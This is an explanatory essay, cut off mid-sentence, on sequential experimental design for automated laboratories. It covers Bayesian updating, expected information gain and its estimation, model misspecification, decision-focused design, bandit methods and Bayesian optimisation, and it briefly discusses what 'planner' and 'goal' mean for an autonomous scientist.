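# Choosing the next experiment: sequential design in automated science, and whether it takes a planner with goals

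## What it means to choose experiments one after another

Sequential experimental design means choosing each experiment based on the results so far. A chemist who picks tomorrow's reaction temperature after reading today's yield does this informally. Statisticians have treated it as a mathematical problem since the 1940s. Over the past two decades, engineers have built it into self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm chooses experiments, robotic equipment runs them, and the algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones.

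Careful choice matters because most laboratories don't have enough time, material or instrument hours to try everything. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an estimate for an automated chemistry system in which each extra injection of reagent multiplies the number of possible recipes. Trying every recipe would take hours with one injection and up to 10^47 years with 32.

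### The loop in a dose study

Chaloner and Verdinelli's *Bayesian Experimental Design* gives the example of a University of Minnesota laboratory that measured the potency of drug batches by estimating the LD50, the dose that kills half the mice receiving it. The laboratory usually tested six equally spaced doses, giving each dose to ten mice and counting the survivors a week later. In two typical runs, the doses ranged from 2.5 to 5.0.

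Statisticians call the controllable settings of an experiment its design. In this test, the design is the dose and the number of mice, the outcome is the number of deaths, and the unknown quantity is the LD50. The laboratory has beliefs about the LD50 before any mouse receives a dose, because it has already tested dozens of similar batches. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses those beliefs. Bayes's rule uses the outcome to update the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior.

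In a simplified, made-up example, suppose the LD50 can only be 4.0, 4.5 or 5.0, and the laboratory gives each value a prior probability of one third. Suppose also that a mouse on a dose of 4.5 has a 70% chance of dying if the LD50 is 4.0, a 50% chance if it is 4.5 and a 30% chance if it is 5.0. The laboratory gives that dose to ten mice and seven die. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seven deaths under that candidate, then rescales the three products so that they add up to one. The posterior probabilities are about 68% for 4.0, 30% for 4.5 and 2% for 5.0.

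That posterior is the prior for the next experiment, and some doses would now teach the laboratory very little. If the odds of death climb with the dose at a steady rate, a dose of 2.5 kills about 7%, 3% or 1% of mice under the three candidates. Nearly all of another ten mice would survive whichever candidate was right, and the probabilities would shift only a little. A dose between 4.0 and 4.5 would separate the two values that are still plausible much better. So the laboratory picks a dose in that range, waits for the result, updates again, and repeats this until it runs out of mice or money. Loredo, in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, calls this the Observation–Inference–Design cycle and points out that its last stage differs in kind from the others. Picking the next experiment is a decision, so it needs some statement of what a result would be worth as well as a prediction of what the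 result might be.

The dose study starts from a known curve with only a few unknown numbers in it. Nobody has such a curve for how the stiffness of a new polymer blend depends on its recipe, so in cases like this the laboratory fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of untried experiments, with error bars. An algorithm then ranks the candidate recipes by an acquisition function, a score that is typically higher for recipes with good predicted results or wide error bars. In both cases, the choice depends on a model of data that nobody has yet collected. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, say this dependence is arguably unavoidable, and that rules of thumb can do better when an accurate model is unavailable.

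### Fixed, batch and adaptive designs

The Minnesota laboratory did not in fact run a loop. It settled the doses in advance and used the same type of plan in 54 experiments on one drug, for convenience. That is a fixed design: no result affects any later setting. An adaptive design chooses each setting after seeing the previous outcome. In between lies the batch design common in automated laboratories, which runs a group of experiments in parallel, reads all the results and then chooses the next group. (Usage varies. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, apply "batch" to a plan that is fixed from start to finish.)

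Adaptive designs usually extract more from the same number of experiments, as Rainforth and colleagues note, but they can take longer. In the mouse test each outcome takes a week, so giving six doses one after another would take six weeks, while the fixed plan takes one. For some problems, feedback has no benefit. Loredo explains that when the outcome depends linearly on the unknown quantities and the noise follows a bell curve of known width, the measured values affect the centre of the posterior but not its width. The most informative next measurement is then the same whatever the earlier results were, so the experimenter can plan every measurement at the start without losing information.

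Choosing experiments one after another also creates a statistical hazard, because an experimenter who can react to the data can stop when the results look favourable. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered an experimenter who keeps sampling until a standard significance test crosses its threshold. The test is certain to cross it eventually even if no effect exists, and even if the threshold allows only one false alarm in a thousand for a sample of fixed size. A statistician who analyses an adaptive experiment as though its size had been fixed beforehand can therefore get the wrong answer.

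Robbins used another small problem to show what makes adaptive design hard even for an honest experimenter. The task is to estimate the difference between the averages of two populations with a fixed total number of measurements. The best split is in proportion to how much each population varies. The experimenter doesn't know the variability beforehand, but can use some measurements to estimate it and then divide the rest accordingly. A small preliminary sample gives a poor estimate, while a large one leaves too few measurements to benefit from the estimate. Robbins thought this dilemma was characteristic of all sequential design problems.

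### Origins

Until shortly before Robbins wrote, statistical theory dealt almost entirely with samples whose size was set in advance. Robbins attributed this partly to the mathematics and partly to history, since scientists tended to consult a statistician, if at all, only after the experiment was over. The first departure came from factory inspection, where Harold Dodge and Harry Romig devised a scheme in which an inspector draws a small sample from a lot, accepts the lot if the sample contains few defective items, rejects it if it contains many, and draws a second sample only if the number falls in between. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and others extended this to sequential analysis, in which the inspector may stop after any item. In some circumstances this greatly reduces the average number of items needed for a given error rate. Prasanta Mahalanobis had meanwhile used small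 preliminary surveys to plan a census of the land under jute in Bengal, without a theory to guide him.

These methods are mostly for deciding when to stop. Robbins asked what to sample next, using the example of two coins of unknown bias. A player chooses which coin to toss each time and earns a dollar for every head. One simple rule is to stay with a coin after heads and switch after tails. In the long run, this rule loses at most about 17 cents a toss compared with always tossing the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose 50 cents. Such problems later became known as multi-armed bandits, after the slot machine. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Robbins, lists them among the research areas he created.

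Unlike the player with the coins, who wants money, a scientist may only want to know something. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for that case, drawing on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Under this measure, an experiment's value is the information it provides, given what the experimenter believed beforehand. By 1972 Lindley had included it in a general account in which the experimenter states a utility and picks the design with the highest expected utility. Laboratories were slow to adopt this approach. In the mid-1990s Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one publication in which researchers had formally applied Bayesian ideas to a real scientific experiment before running it, and heavy computation remained an obstacle long afterwards.

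Laboratory robots have a separate origin. Drug companies built them to test large libraries of compounds, a job that needs speed and very little choice. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, the step from automated handling to automated reasoning came with Adam, a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics. Its builders described its closed loop in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009.

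### The loop as a decision problem

Huan and Marzouk put the procedure in the standard mathematical form that engineers use for controlling machines over time. The state is everything relevant to the next choice: the current posterior, which summarises the data so far, and physical facts such as how many mice are left. The action is the next design. The outcome then leads to a new state, with the posterior updated by Bayes's rule and the mice used subtracted from the total.

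A policy is a rule that maps the history of experiments and results to the next design. Robbins's stay-or-switch rule is a policy that uses only the last toss. A fixed design is the limiting case of a policy that ignores the results altogether. To compare policies one needs a reward, and Huan and Marzouk allow for two kinds, one attached to each experiment and one to the state at the end. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a policy π over *n* experiments is

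U(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V ]

where r₁ to rₙ are the rewards of the individual experiments (negative if they are costs), V is the value of the final state, and E is the average over all the outcomes that might occur. The best policy is the one with the highest U.

The same equipment and surrogate model can call for quite different experiments, depending on how r and V are defined. With the coins, every head pays immediately, so all the reward is in the r terms and each toss spent on learning costs money. For the mouse test, V could measure how much the final posterior has narrowed, while the r terms account for the price of the animals. A laboratory looking for a strong material might set V to the strength of the best sample it has found, so a failed sample would do no harm beyond its cost.

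The horizon is the number of future experiments that a choice takes into account. A myopic, or greedy, method has a horizon of one. It picks the experiment with the best immediate score, as if it were the last. The computation grows quickly with longer horizons. With six doses to choose from and zero to ten deaths possible among ten mice, one experiment has 66 combinations of dose and outcome, two in a row have 4,356, and six have about 83 billion. Huan and Marzouk show that the greedy method is a special case of the full problem and is in general suboptimal, because it doesn't account for how an experiment can make later ones more useful.

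### What "planner" and "goal" can mean

The formula does not determine what sort of machine should carry it out. One much-debated claim is that a useful autonomous scientist has to be a planner with goals. This could be a modest technical remark or a strong thesis about artificial agents, depending on what "planner" and "goals" mean.

A planner, in the broad sense, is a system that compares courses of action by their predicted results and picks among them. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines planning about as broadly, as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. The stay-or-switch rule meets neither definition because it predicts nothing. A program that scores six doses one step ahead and picks the top one meets both, though only in the weakest sense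 of planning. A stronger sense is multi-step lookahead, where the program compares whole sequences of experiments, including what it would do after each possible result. It might choose a first measurement that reveals little because it makes a more useful one possible later. In both cases, people have listed the available actions beforehand. The strongest sense is open-ended means–end reasoning, where the system starts from a desired result and works out what would bring it about. It can therefore consider steps nobody listed, such as ordering more mice, borrowing a better instrument or asking the head of the laboratory for a larger budget.

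"Goal" also has a range of meanings. It can mean just a score, like U above, to maximise over a fixed set of experiments. If the mice run out, a program with only this kind of goal has nothing left to choose.

A goal can also mean an outcome in the world that the system selects its actions to bring about, by whatever route works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes agency this way, as behaviour that consistently steers towards a target despite obstacles, and gives the example of a chess program that heads for checkmate however its opponent plays. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses a weaker definition, in which a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A recipe optimiser that favours high yields over low ones seems to meet that definition, even though it can affect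 yields only by naming the next recipe. Bengio and colleagues count the range of available actions as a separate ingredient of agency, and treat each ingredient as a matter of degree.

The third meaning is an aim that persists across tasks. Bengio and colleagues argue that any goal needs some lasting internal state to keep track of what the system has chosen to value, but how long that state lasts can vary. An optimiser may hold its objective for one campaign of sixty mice, then start the next with a new objective and no trace of the old one. A system with a persistent aim would carry the same objective from one campaign to the next, and could choose an experiment today to help achieve a result in next year's experiment.

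## Measuring how much an experiment is expected to teach

A laboratory that only wants to know something needs a number for how much it has learned. Lindley's 1956 proposal builds that number from entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If each theory θ on a list has probability p(θ), the entropy of the list is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin flip. Four equally likely theories have an entropy of two bits, which matches the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out if each question halves the list.

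The information gain from a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. In the simplified mouse test, the three candidate values of the LD50 began with equal probabilities, which is 1.58 bits. Seven deaths among ten mice brought this down to 1.02 bits, a gain of 0.56. When the laboratory is choosing the dose, however, it doesn't have the result yet. It has to take every possible number of deaths from zero to ten, work out the posterior that would follow, and average the gains, giving more weight to the more probable numbers. This average is the expected information gain, or EIG:

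EIG(d) = H(θ) − E_y[ H(θ | y) ]

Here d is the design, y is the outcome, and E_y is the average over outcomes. Testing ten mice at a dose of 4.5 has an EIG of about 0.54 bits, compared with about 0.11 bits at the uninformative dose of 2.5.

A single result can also raise the entropy. Suppose a chemist gives theory A a probability of 90% and theory B 10%, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A test comes out positive 10% of the time if A is true and 90% of the time if B is true. A positive result would make the two theories equally probable, raising the uncertainty to one bit and leaving the chemist less sure than before. But a negative result is much more probable, and it would raise the probability of A to almost 99%. The average gain over both results is 0.21 bits, and the average gain from a test can never be negative.

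### Four theories and a coin

Suppose four theories, A to D, each have a probability of 25%. A noiseless test is positive if A or B is true and negative if C or D is. Either result leaves two theories, so the entropy falls from two bits to one and the EIG is 1 bit. Another noiseless test is positive only if A is true. A quarter of the time it identifies A as the true theory and gains two bits. The rest of the time it leaves three theories and gains only 0.42 bits. Its EIG is the average, 0.81 bits, which is lower than the first test's even though only the second test can identify the true theory immediately. Flipping a coin unrelated to the theories leaves their probabilities unchanged, so its EIG is zero.

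The same numbers come out of a calculation that starts from the outcome. Entropy is an average of logarithms, so EIG is the average of log₂ [p(θ | y) / p(θ)] over all pairs of theory and outcome, weighted by how probable each pair is. By Bayes's rule, that ratio equals p(y | θ) / p(y), the chance of the outcome under one theory divided by its chance averaged over all of them. Substituting gives

EIG(d) = H(y) − E_θ[ H(y | θ) ]

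H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the experiment, and H(y | θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if someone revealed the true theory. The difference is the mutual information between theory and outcome. It is symmetric, meaning that on average, learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about the theory by as much as learning the theory would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

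| Experiment | Uncertainty about the outcome (bits) | Average uncertainty if the theory were known (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless test, two theories against two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noiseless test, one theory against three | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Two against two, wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated coin flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before EIG became practical, statisticians used other scores, mostly based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data would pin down a parameter near its true value. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the experimenter doesn't know the true value. In the mouse test, for example, the dose with the most Fisher information is the LD50, which is what the test is trying to find. EIG avoids this problem by averaging over the prior. On average, the gains from successive experiments add up to the gain from the whole series, but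 choosing the experiment with the highest EIG at each step may not produce the highest total.

A program that ranks designs by EIG is a planner only in the weakest sense. It maximises a property of its own probabilities, with no reference to yields, profits or anything else in the laboratory. This is part of such a score's appeal for Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no outcomes.

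### Why unpredictable outcomes can be worthless

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which data points to have measured or labelled. A common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the point whose outcome is hardest to predict. In the table, this means ranking by uncertainty about the outcome, which puts the coin flip level with the best test and above the one-against-three test. Repeating a noiseless test would score zero, but the coin stays just as unpredictable, so a program that ranks this way will eventually do nothing but flip the coin. Rolling an unrelated six-sided die would score 2.58 bits and rank first from the start.

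Laboratories and datasets contain many sources of randomness like these coins, such as loose electrical contacts and photographs too blurred for anyone to label. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) avoids them by taking the total uncertainty about a result and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the right theory were known. In practice, a program samples several plausible settings of a model's parameters and compares their predictions. If two settings both give a smudged digit a 50% chance of being a 3 and a 50% chance of being an 8, the combined prediction has one bit of uncertainty, but so does each separate prediction, and the score is zero. If one setting gives 95% to the 3 and the other gives 95% to the 8, the combined prediction still has one bit of uncertainty, but each separate prediction has only 0.29 bits. The score is 0.71, and the label is worth obtaining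 because it will be strong evidence against one of the settings.

BALD is EIG for the model's parameters, as Rainforth and colleagues point out. The subtraction also works for other targets. *Practical Bayesian Algorithm Execution via Posterior Sampling* (2024) applies it to the output an algorithm would give if someone could run it on an unknown function. The protection always depends on the model describing the noise correctly. If the model wrongly links the coin to the theories, the coin will get a positive score.

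### What the calculation costs

A computer can find the EIG immediately when there are three candidate values and eleven possible death counts. The calculation is harder with continuous measurements and dozens of unknown parameters, because it requires a separate posterior for every possible outcome of every design under consideration, and computing even one posterior can be slow. *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* (Foster, 2021) treats this nested computation as a fundamental obstacle to using the method.

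Nested Monte Carlo replaces the exact averages with random samples. The program draws a set of parameter values from the prior, simulates an outcome, and calculates how probable that outcome is given those values. It then draws M new sets from the prior to estimate the outcome's average probability, and takes the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It averages the results over N simulated outcomes, so the amount of computation grows as N times M. The estimate tends to be too high, because the method subtracts the logarithm of a noisy average, which is too low on average. The convergence rates that Rainforth and colleagues give imply that making the typical error ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times as much for ordinary sampling.

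The error can be very large. *Beyond Expected Information Gain* (Wu, Liang and Yang, 2026) describes a problem with 64 unknown quantities and precise measurements, for which the EIG can be calculated exactly. For one design the true EIG was 262 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Nested Monte Carlo, with 64 simulated outcomes and 512 prior draws for each, returned about 134,000. Hardly any of the 512 draws can have landed near the values that produced the data, so the estimated average probability was close to zero and the ratio became far too large. This was a basic version of the method, and one tailored to the problem could do much better.

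Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation required. In 2022, Takashi Goda and colleagues removed the bias by writing the ideal estimate as an infinite series of corrections and sampling one correction at random, weighted to compensate for the ones left out. This restores the convergence rate of ordinary sampling, though each sample can still take a lot of computation.

Variational methods instead learn an approximation once and reuse it. Nearby outcomes have similar probabilities, so a program can fit a function to the average probability of every outcome rather than estimating each from scratch. The total computation is then the sum of the fitting and averaging steps rather than their product. Rainforth and colleagues explain that approximating the outcome probabilities this way gives an upper bound on EIG, while approximating the posterior gives a lower bound. The lower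 bound is the useful one for choosing a design because a program can raise it by improving either the design or the approximation, whereas raising an upper bound might only make the approximation worse.

A valid bound can still rank designs badly. Wu and colleagues tested a case in which the measurement reveals the square of each unknown but not its sign, so the posterior has two separate peaks. They approximated it with a single bell curve, which has to put most of its weight in the empty space between the peaks to cover them both. The approximation was worst for the most informative experiments, and the bounds ranked the five designs in exactly reverse order. The best design had a true EIG of 21.1 and a lower bound of −13.9, while the worst had a true EIG of 2.1 and a lower bound of 1.2.

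*Reverse-Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo for Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design* (Callahan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs less computation to plan an experiment in simulation. Standard sequential Monte Carlo starts with samples from the prior and gradually increases the influence of the data until the samples represent the posterior. This takes a lot of computation because the location of the posterior is unknown at the start. But when the program has simulated the data itself, it already has the parameter values that generated them, and these are one draw from the posterior. The new method starts from that draw and works backwards to the prior.

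One draw gives a rough answer for one simulated dataset. But Callahan and colleagues observed that most of the error in an EIG estimate often comes from differences between datasets, so perfecting each answer is largely a waste of computation. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer likelihood evaluations (calculations of how probable some parameter values make the data) on three models: a spring and mass, the deformation of a metal, and the search for a signal's source. Each model has only four to six unknown parameters, so the gains may not carry over to problems with 64.

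### When the true theory is not on the list

A more accurate estimate of EIG doesn't help if the model is wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true relationship. Foster notes that classical Bayesian design assumes this never happens. The four-theory example shows what goes wrong when the model is misspecified.

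Suppose the true theory is a fifth one, E, which nobody listed. The laboratory runs one noiseless test that separates A and B from C and D, then another that separates A and C from B and D. Each of the four possible pairs of results fits exactly one listed theory, so the program gains the full two bits of information and ends up assigning 100% probability to a false theory. Every further experiment now has an EIG of zero, even one that would expose the mistake because the surviving theory predicts a positive result with certainty and E predicts a negative one.

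The choice of data can make matters worse. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line, where the EIG for the line's coefficients is highest at the two ends of the range, whatever the prior. A laboratory might study an enzyme between 20 and 80 degrees and assume that activity changes linearly with temperature, when it actually peaks in the middle. The program would measure repeatedly at 20 and 80, find low activity at both, and fit a flat line. If the noise level is known, the posterior narrows at the same rate whatever the measurements are, so the reported progress would look the same if the line were correct. Another scientist could not repair the analysis later with a better model, because there would be no measurements from the middle.

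This hazard differs from the one Robbins found in stopping when the results look favourable. Foster shows that in a Bayesian analysis, the rule for choosing each design cancels out of the posterior, so adaptive choice by itself doesn't distort the answer. But this protection holds only if the model used for the analysis is right.

### Scores that allow for a wrong model

*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes two scores to use alongside EIG. One measures how much information an experiment designed with a faulty model would gain or lose relative to the true model. The other favours experiments whose data would discriminate between models, so it would give the neglected test of theory E some value. But somebody has to supply an alternative model to compare with, and the test was neglected because nobody had thought of E.

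Another approach is to trust the model less. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats design as a game against an adversary who may alter the model's predictions, by up to a fixed amount, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The best design has the highest score under the adversary's most damaging changes. The solution raises each theory's probability of the data to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes's rule, which weakens the evidence. With α at one half, seven deaths among ten mice would give the three LD50 candidates 54%, 36% and 10%, instead of 68%, 30% and 2%. The method approaches ordinary EIG as α approaches 1, and every experiment's score approaches zero as α approaches 0. The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, which means judging in advance how wrong the model might be.

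*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the probability of the data with a loss function that can be less sensitive to a bad model. In its experiments, the method performs about as well as standard design when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues consider such methods practical but ad hoc, because they don't derive from a single account of how the model could be wrong.

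Wu and colleagues attribute part of EIG's fragility to its logarithm. If a fast surrogate model gives almost no probability to something that can happen, the ratio inside the logarithm becomes extreme, and a tiny error in a rare case can dominate the score. They replace the logarithmic measure with integral probability metrics, which compare two distributions by the largest difference in their averages over a chosen family of functions. The Wasserstein distance, for example, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prior into the posterior. EIG ignores how far it moves, so shifting belief from an LD50 of 4.0 to 4.1 can count for as much as shifting it from 4.0 to 8.0.

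Wu and colleagues prove that, for metrics whose functions stay within fixed limits, the error in the score is at most proportional to the average error in the model's predicted probabilities. The Wasserstein distance needs extra conditions on extreme values. Small prediction errors therefore lead to only small errors in the score. But if the model lacks the true theory, its prediction error can be large, and the bound then does not rule out a badly wrong score.

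In a test with 81 candidate designs for learning a person's preferences, the Wasserstein score took 0.3 seconds per design to compute and EIG took about 14 seconds, although the EIG program included a slow extra step that other estimators avoid. Eleven designs came within 20% of the best Wasserstein score, but only two came within 20% of the best EIG, and a broader peak is easier to find. When the search was limited to every eighth candidate, the best design it found fell short of the best overall by an average of 23% of the available range of scores with EIG and 5% with the Wasserstein distance. Each shortfall is measured on that score's own scale, so the results show that the Wasserstein score is easier to optimise but not that its designs teach more.

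### Scoring an experiment by the decision it serves

Even with a correct model, choosing experiments by EIG can waste effort on the wrong question. Suppose that theories A and B both call for one drug, while C and D call for another. A test that separates A and B from C and D settles which drug the doctor should use. Separating A and C from B and D doesn't help her choose, yet both tests have an EIG of one bit.

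In its simplest version, the remedy is to measure information about one quantity of interest and ignore the other parameters, as *Goal-Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments for Large-Scale Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2018) does for sensor placement. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) traces the remedy to a 1979 formulation by the statistician José Bernardo, which predates most methods for computing EIG. The same objection applies to BALD, because people usually train a classifier for its predictions and have no interest in its parameters.

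*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) scores an experiment by the cost of the decision that will follow it. The method, GoBOED, first trains a neural network to approximate the posterior for any design and outcome. For each simulated outcome, an optimiser then finds the lowest-cost decision that satisfies a safety constraint with a required probability under that posterior. GoBOED averages these costs and adjusts the design to lower the average. Go and colleagues prove that, when the constraints depend on the parameters in a simple linear way, uncertainty irrelevant to the decision does not affect this adjustment.

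In a simulated epidemic, health officials can count infections on only one day before setting quarantine rates. Expected information gain (EIG) is highest on day 5, but the expected cost of quarantine is close to its lowest from about day 7 to day 11. In a drug-dosing problem with a single blood sample, EIG is highest at hour 17, while the dose needed to reach the target concentration is lowest for samples taken at around hours 22 to 23. The difference matters less here because any time from about hour 15 to hour 23, including hour 17, does nearly as well.

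GoBOED's score depends on the cost of quarantine or the size of a dose, so a practical aim guides the choice of experiment, but the program controls only the time of one measurement. It handles only decisions whose costs and constraints are convex, which means an optimiser can't get stuck on a solution that is worse than the best one. It also calculates costs with the same model that predicts the data, so a wrong model of the epidemic would also lead it to choose the wrong day for the measurement.

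## Searching for a good material or drug with bandits and Bayesian optimisation

A chemist who needs one high-yielding recipe doesn't need an accurate model of all the poor ones. Suppose a surrogate model predicts a yield of 20 for one untested recipe, give or take 10, and 65 for another, give or take 5. Measuring the first would remove more uncertainty, so a score based on information would tend to favour it. But if the laboratory already has a recipe that yields 70, the first has almost no chance of beating it, while the second might. Formica, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Innovation and Efficiency*, use this difference to separate two methods that run the same loop. Active learning reduces the model's uncertainty, while Bayesian optimisation looks for the candidate with the best result. (Collecting as many good candidates as possible is a further problem, called active search.)

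### Two kinds of regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays a random amount with its own fixed average, which the player can learn about only by playing that arm. Robbins's two coins are a two-armed bandit. In a laboratory, an arm might be a catalyst, a treatment or a whole recipe.

Regret measures how far the player falls short of someone who knew the best arm from the start. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over every trial, while simple regret counts only the shortfall of the arm the player recommends at the end. If the best catalyst yields 80 on average and another yields 70, thirty runs with the worse one add 300 points of cumulative regret. If the chemist then recommends the better one, the simple regret is zero. In the related task of best-arm identification, recommending any arm other than the best counts as an error,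 however small the shortfall.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, choosing the worse treatment harms the patient who gets it, so cumulative regret matters. A company testing skin creams loses only the cost of the test when a cream performs badly, so it cares about the quality of the cream it eventually sells.

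These aims can lead to opposite choices. Suppose option A has averaged 70 over a hundred tests, option B has averaged 68 over three, and one test remains. The last patient should get A, because no later patient in the trial can benefit from learning more about B. The last cream test should go to B, because one more result could hardly move A's average but might move B's enough to change which cream the company sells.

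Bubeck and colleagues proved that the conflict is unavoidable in the long run: the less cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be for some arrangement of the arms. Methods with the lowest cumulative regret test each inferior arm a number of times roughly proportional to the logarithm of the total number of trials. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 only doubles that number, so evidence against the inferior arms builds up slowly, and a method that tests all arms equally eventually gives better recommendations. Most laboratories have small budgets, however, and Bubeck and colleagues found that with small or moderate budgets, methods designed for low cumulative regret can recommend better arms than equal testing does.

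Arms that are nearly as good as the best one account for most of the difficulty of finding it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, measures this difficulty by adding up 1/Δ² over the inferior arms, where Δ is the gap between an arm's average and the best arm's average. An arm one point behind therefore adds a hundred times as much difficulty as an arm ten points behind. Sequential elimination algorithms, the subject of *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016), drop the weakest arms after each round and spend the remaining budget on the others.

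### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

The simplest rule, always choosing the arm with the best estimate so far, can get stuck on an inferior arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the program tries the worst arm first and it succeeds twice, the arm's estimated success rate rises well above the 50% that the program assumes for untested arms. Further trials bring the estimate down towards 70%, which is still above 50%, so the program may never try the others.

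Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, avoids this by exploring at random, but only where an arm has a real chance of being the best. For arms that either succeed or fail, it works as follows:

1. Give each arm a probability distribution over its possible success rates. Before any trials, every rate from 0% to 100% is usually equally likely.
2. Draw one success rate at random from each arm's distribution.
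3. Test the arm with the highest draw.
4. Update that arm's distribution by Bayes's rule and return to step 2.

Suppose the first arm has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The first arm's draw is nearly always close to 60% and the second's close to 40%. The third arm's draw varies widely and is the highest about 18% of the time. The program therefore picks the first arm about 82% of the time, the second almost never, and the third about 18% of the time. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best. A cruder program that occasionally picked an arm at random would waste as many of those random tests on the second arm as it used on the third.

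Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore without randomness. They calculate the highest average payoff that each arm could plausibly have, and test the arm with the highest bound. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a standard version called UCB1 uses

bound = average so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of trials and n is the number for that arm. In the example, the three bounds are about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so UCB1 tests the third arm. No success rate can exceed 1, so the bound of 2.14 is far too generous. If the third arm kept succeeding 40% of the time, UCB1 would test it roughly 140 more times before going back to the first.

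Shrinking the bonus can greatly reduce regret. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that repeatedly recommends 10 items out of 50. UCB1 had a cumulative regret of 711, compared with 160 for a version whose bonus they had tuned to the task. Thompson sampling had a regret of 183 without tuning.

Neither method plans a sequence of future tests. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that neither comes from dynamic programming, the standard way to calculate the best multi-step policy. Thompson sampling explores in the same way however few trials remain, even when there are fewer trials than arms and the player would do better to settle for a decent arm.

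Thompson sampling also skips tests that are useful only for what they reveal, because it never tests an arm that cannot be the best. Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which exactly one of many ordinary arms gives a reward, while an extra arm gives a smaller reward whose size identifies the best arm. With 100 ordinary arms, Thompson sampling would take about 50 tests on average to find the best one, while a single test of the extra arm would be enough.

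### Sharing information between similar recipes

A basic bandit method treats every arm separately, so a test at 60 degrees gives it no information about 61 degrees. This is impractical when there are thousands of recipes or a continuous range of temperatures. Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to carry information between similar candidates.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, such as the possible ways yield depends on the recipe. Before any tests, it gives each recipe an expected yield and a standard deviation, and each pair of recipes a correlation between their yields. A formula called the kernel sets the correlations, which are high for similar recipes and fall towards zero for dissimilar ones. The yields of any group of recipes follow a joint bell curve, so researchers can update all the predictions exactly after each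 test.

The update is simple when there has been only one test and the measurement is exact. If every recipe starts with a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and the tested recipe yields y, then a recipe whose correlation with it is ρ has

new mean = m + ρ(y − m)

new standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

Suppose m is 50, s is 20 and the tested recipe yields 70. A very similar recipe, with a correlation of 0.9, now has a predicted yield of 68 and a standard deviation of 8.7. A very different recipe, with a correlation of 0.1, has a predicted yield of 52 and a standard deviation of 19.9, both almost unchanged. With more than one test, the same calculation uses matrices.

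The kernel has settings, such as how quickly the correlation falls as recipes become less alike, and programs commonly fit these to the data. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, warns that the best-fitting settings are sometimes unreasonable, implying that yields change much too abruptly from one recipe to the next. With such settings the error bars would be wrong, and the choice of experiments depends on them.

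The optimiser starts with a few tests spread across the possible recipes, then repeats the usual loop, each time testing the recipe with the highest acquisition score. Frazier considers the method best suited to problems with fewer than 20 adjustable settings, where the laboratory can run at most a few hundred tests.

### Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Its derivation assumes that one test remains and that the laboratory will then use the best recipe it has tested. A result above the current best is worth the difference. A result below it is worth nothing, because the laboratory can fall back on the recipe it already has. Averaging this gain over all the results that the model considers possible gives

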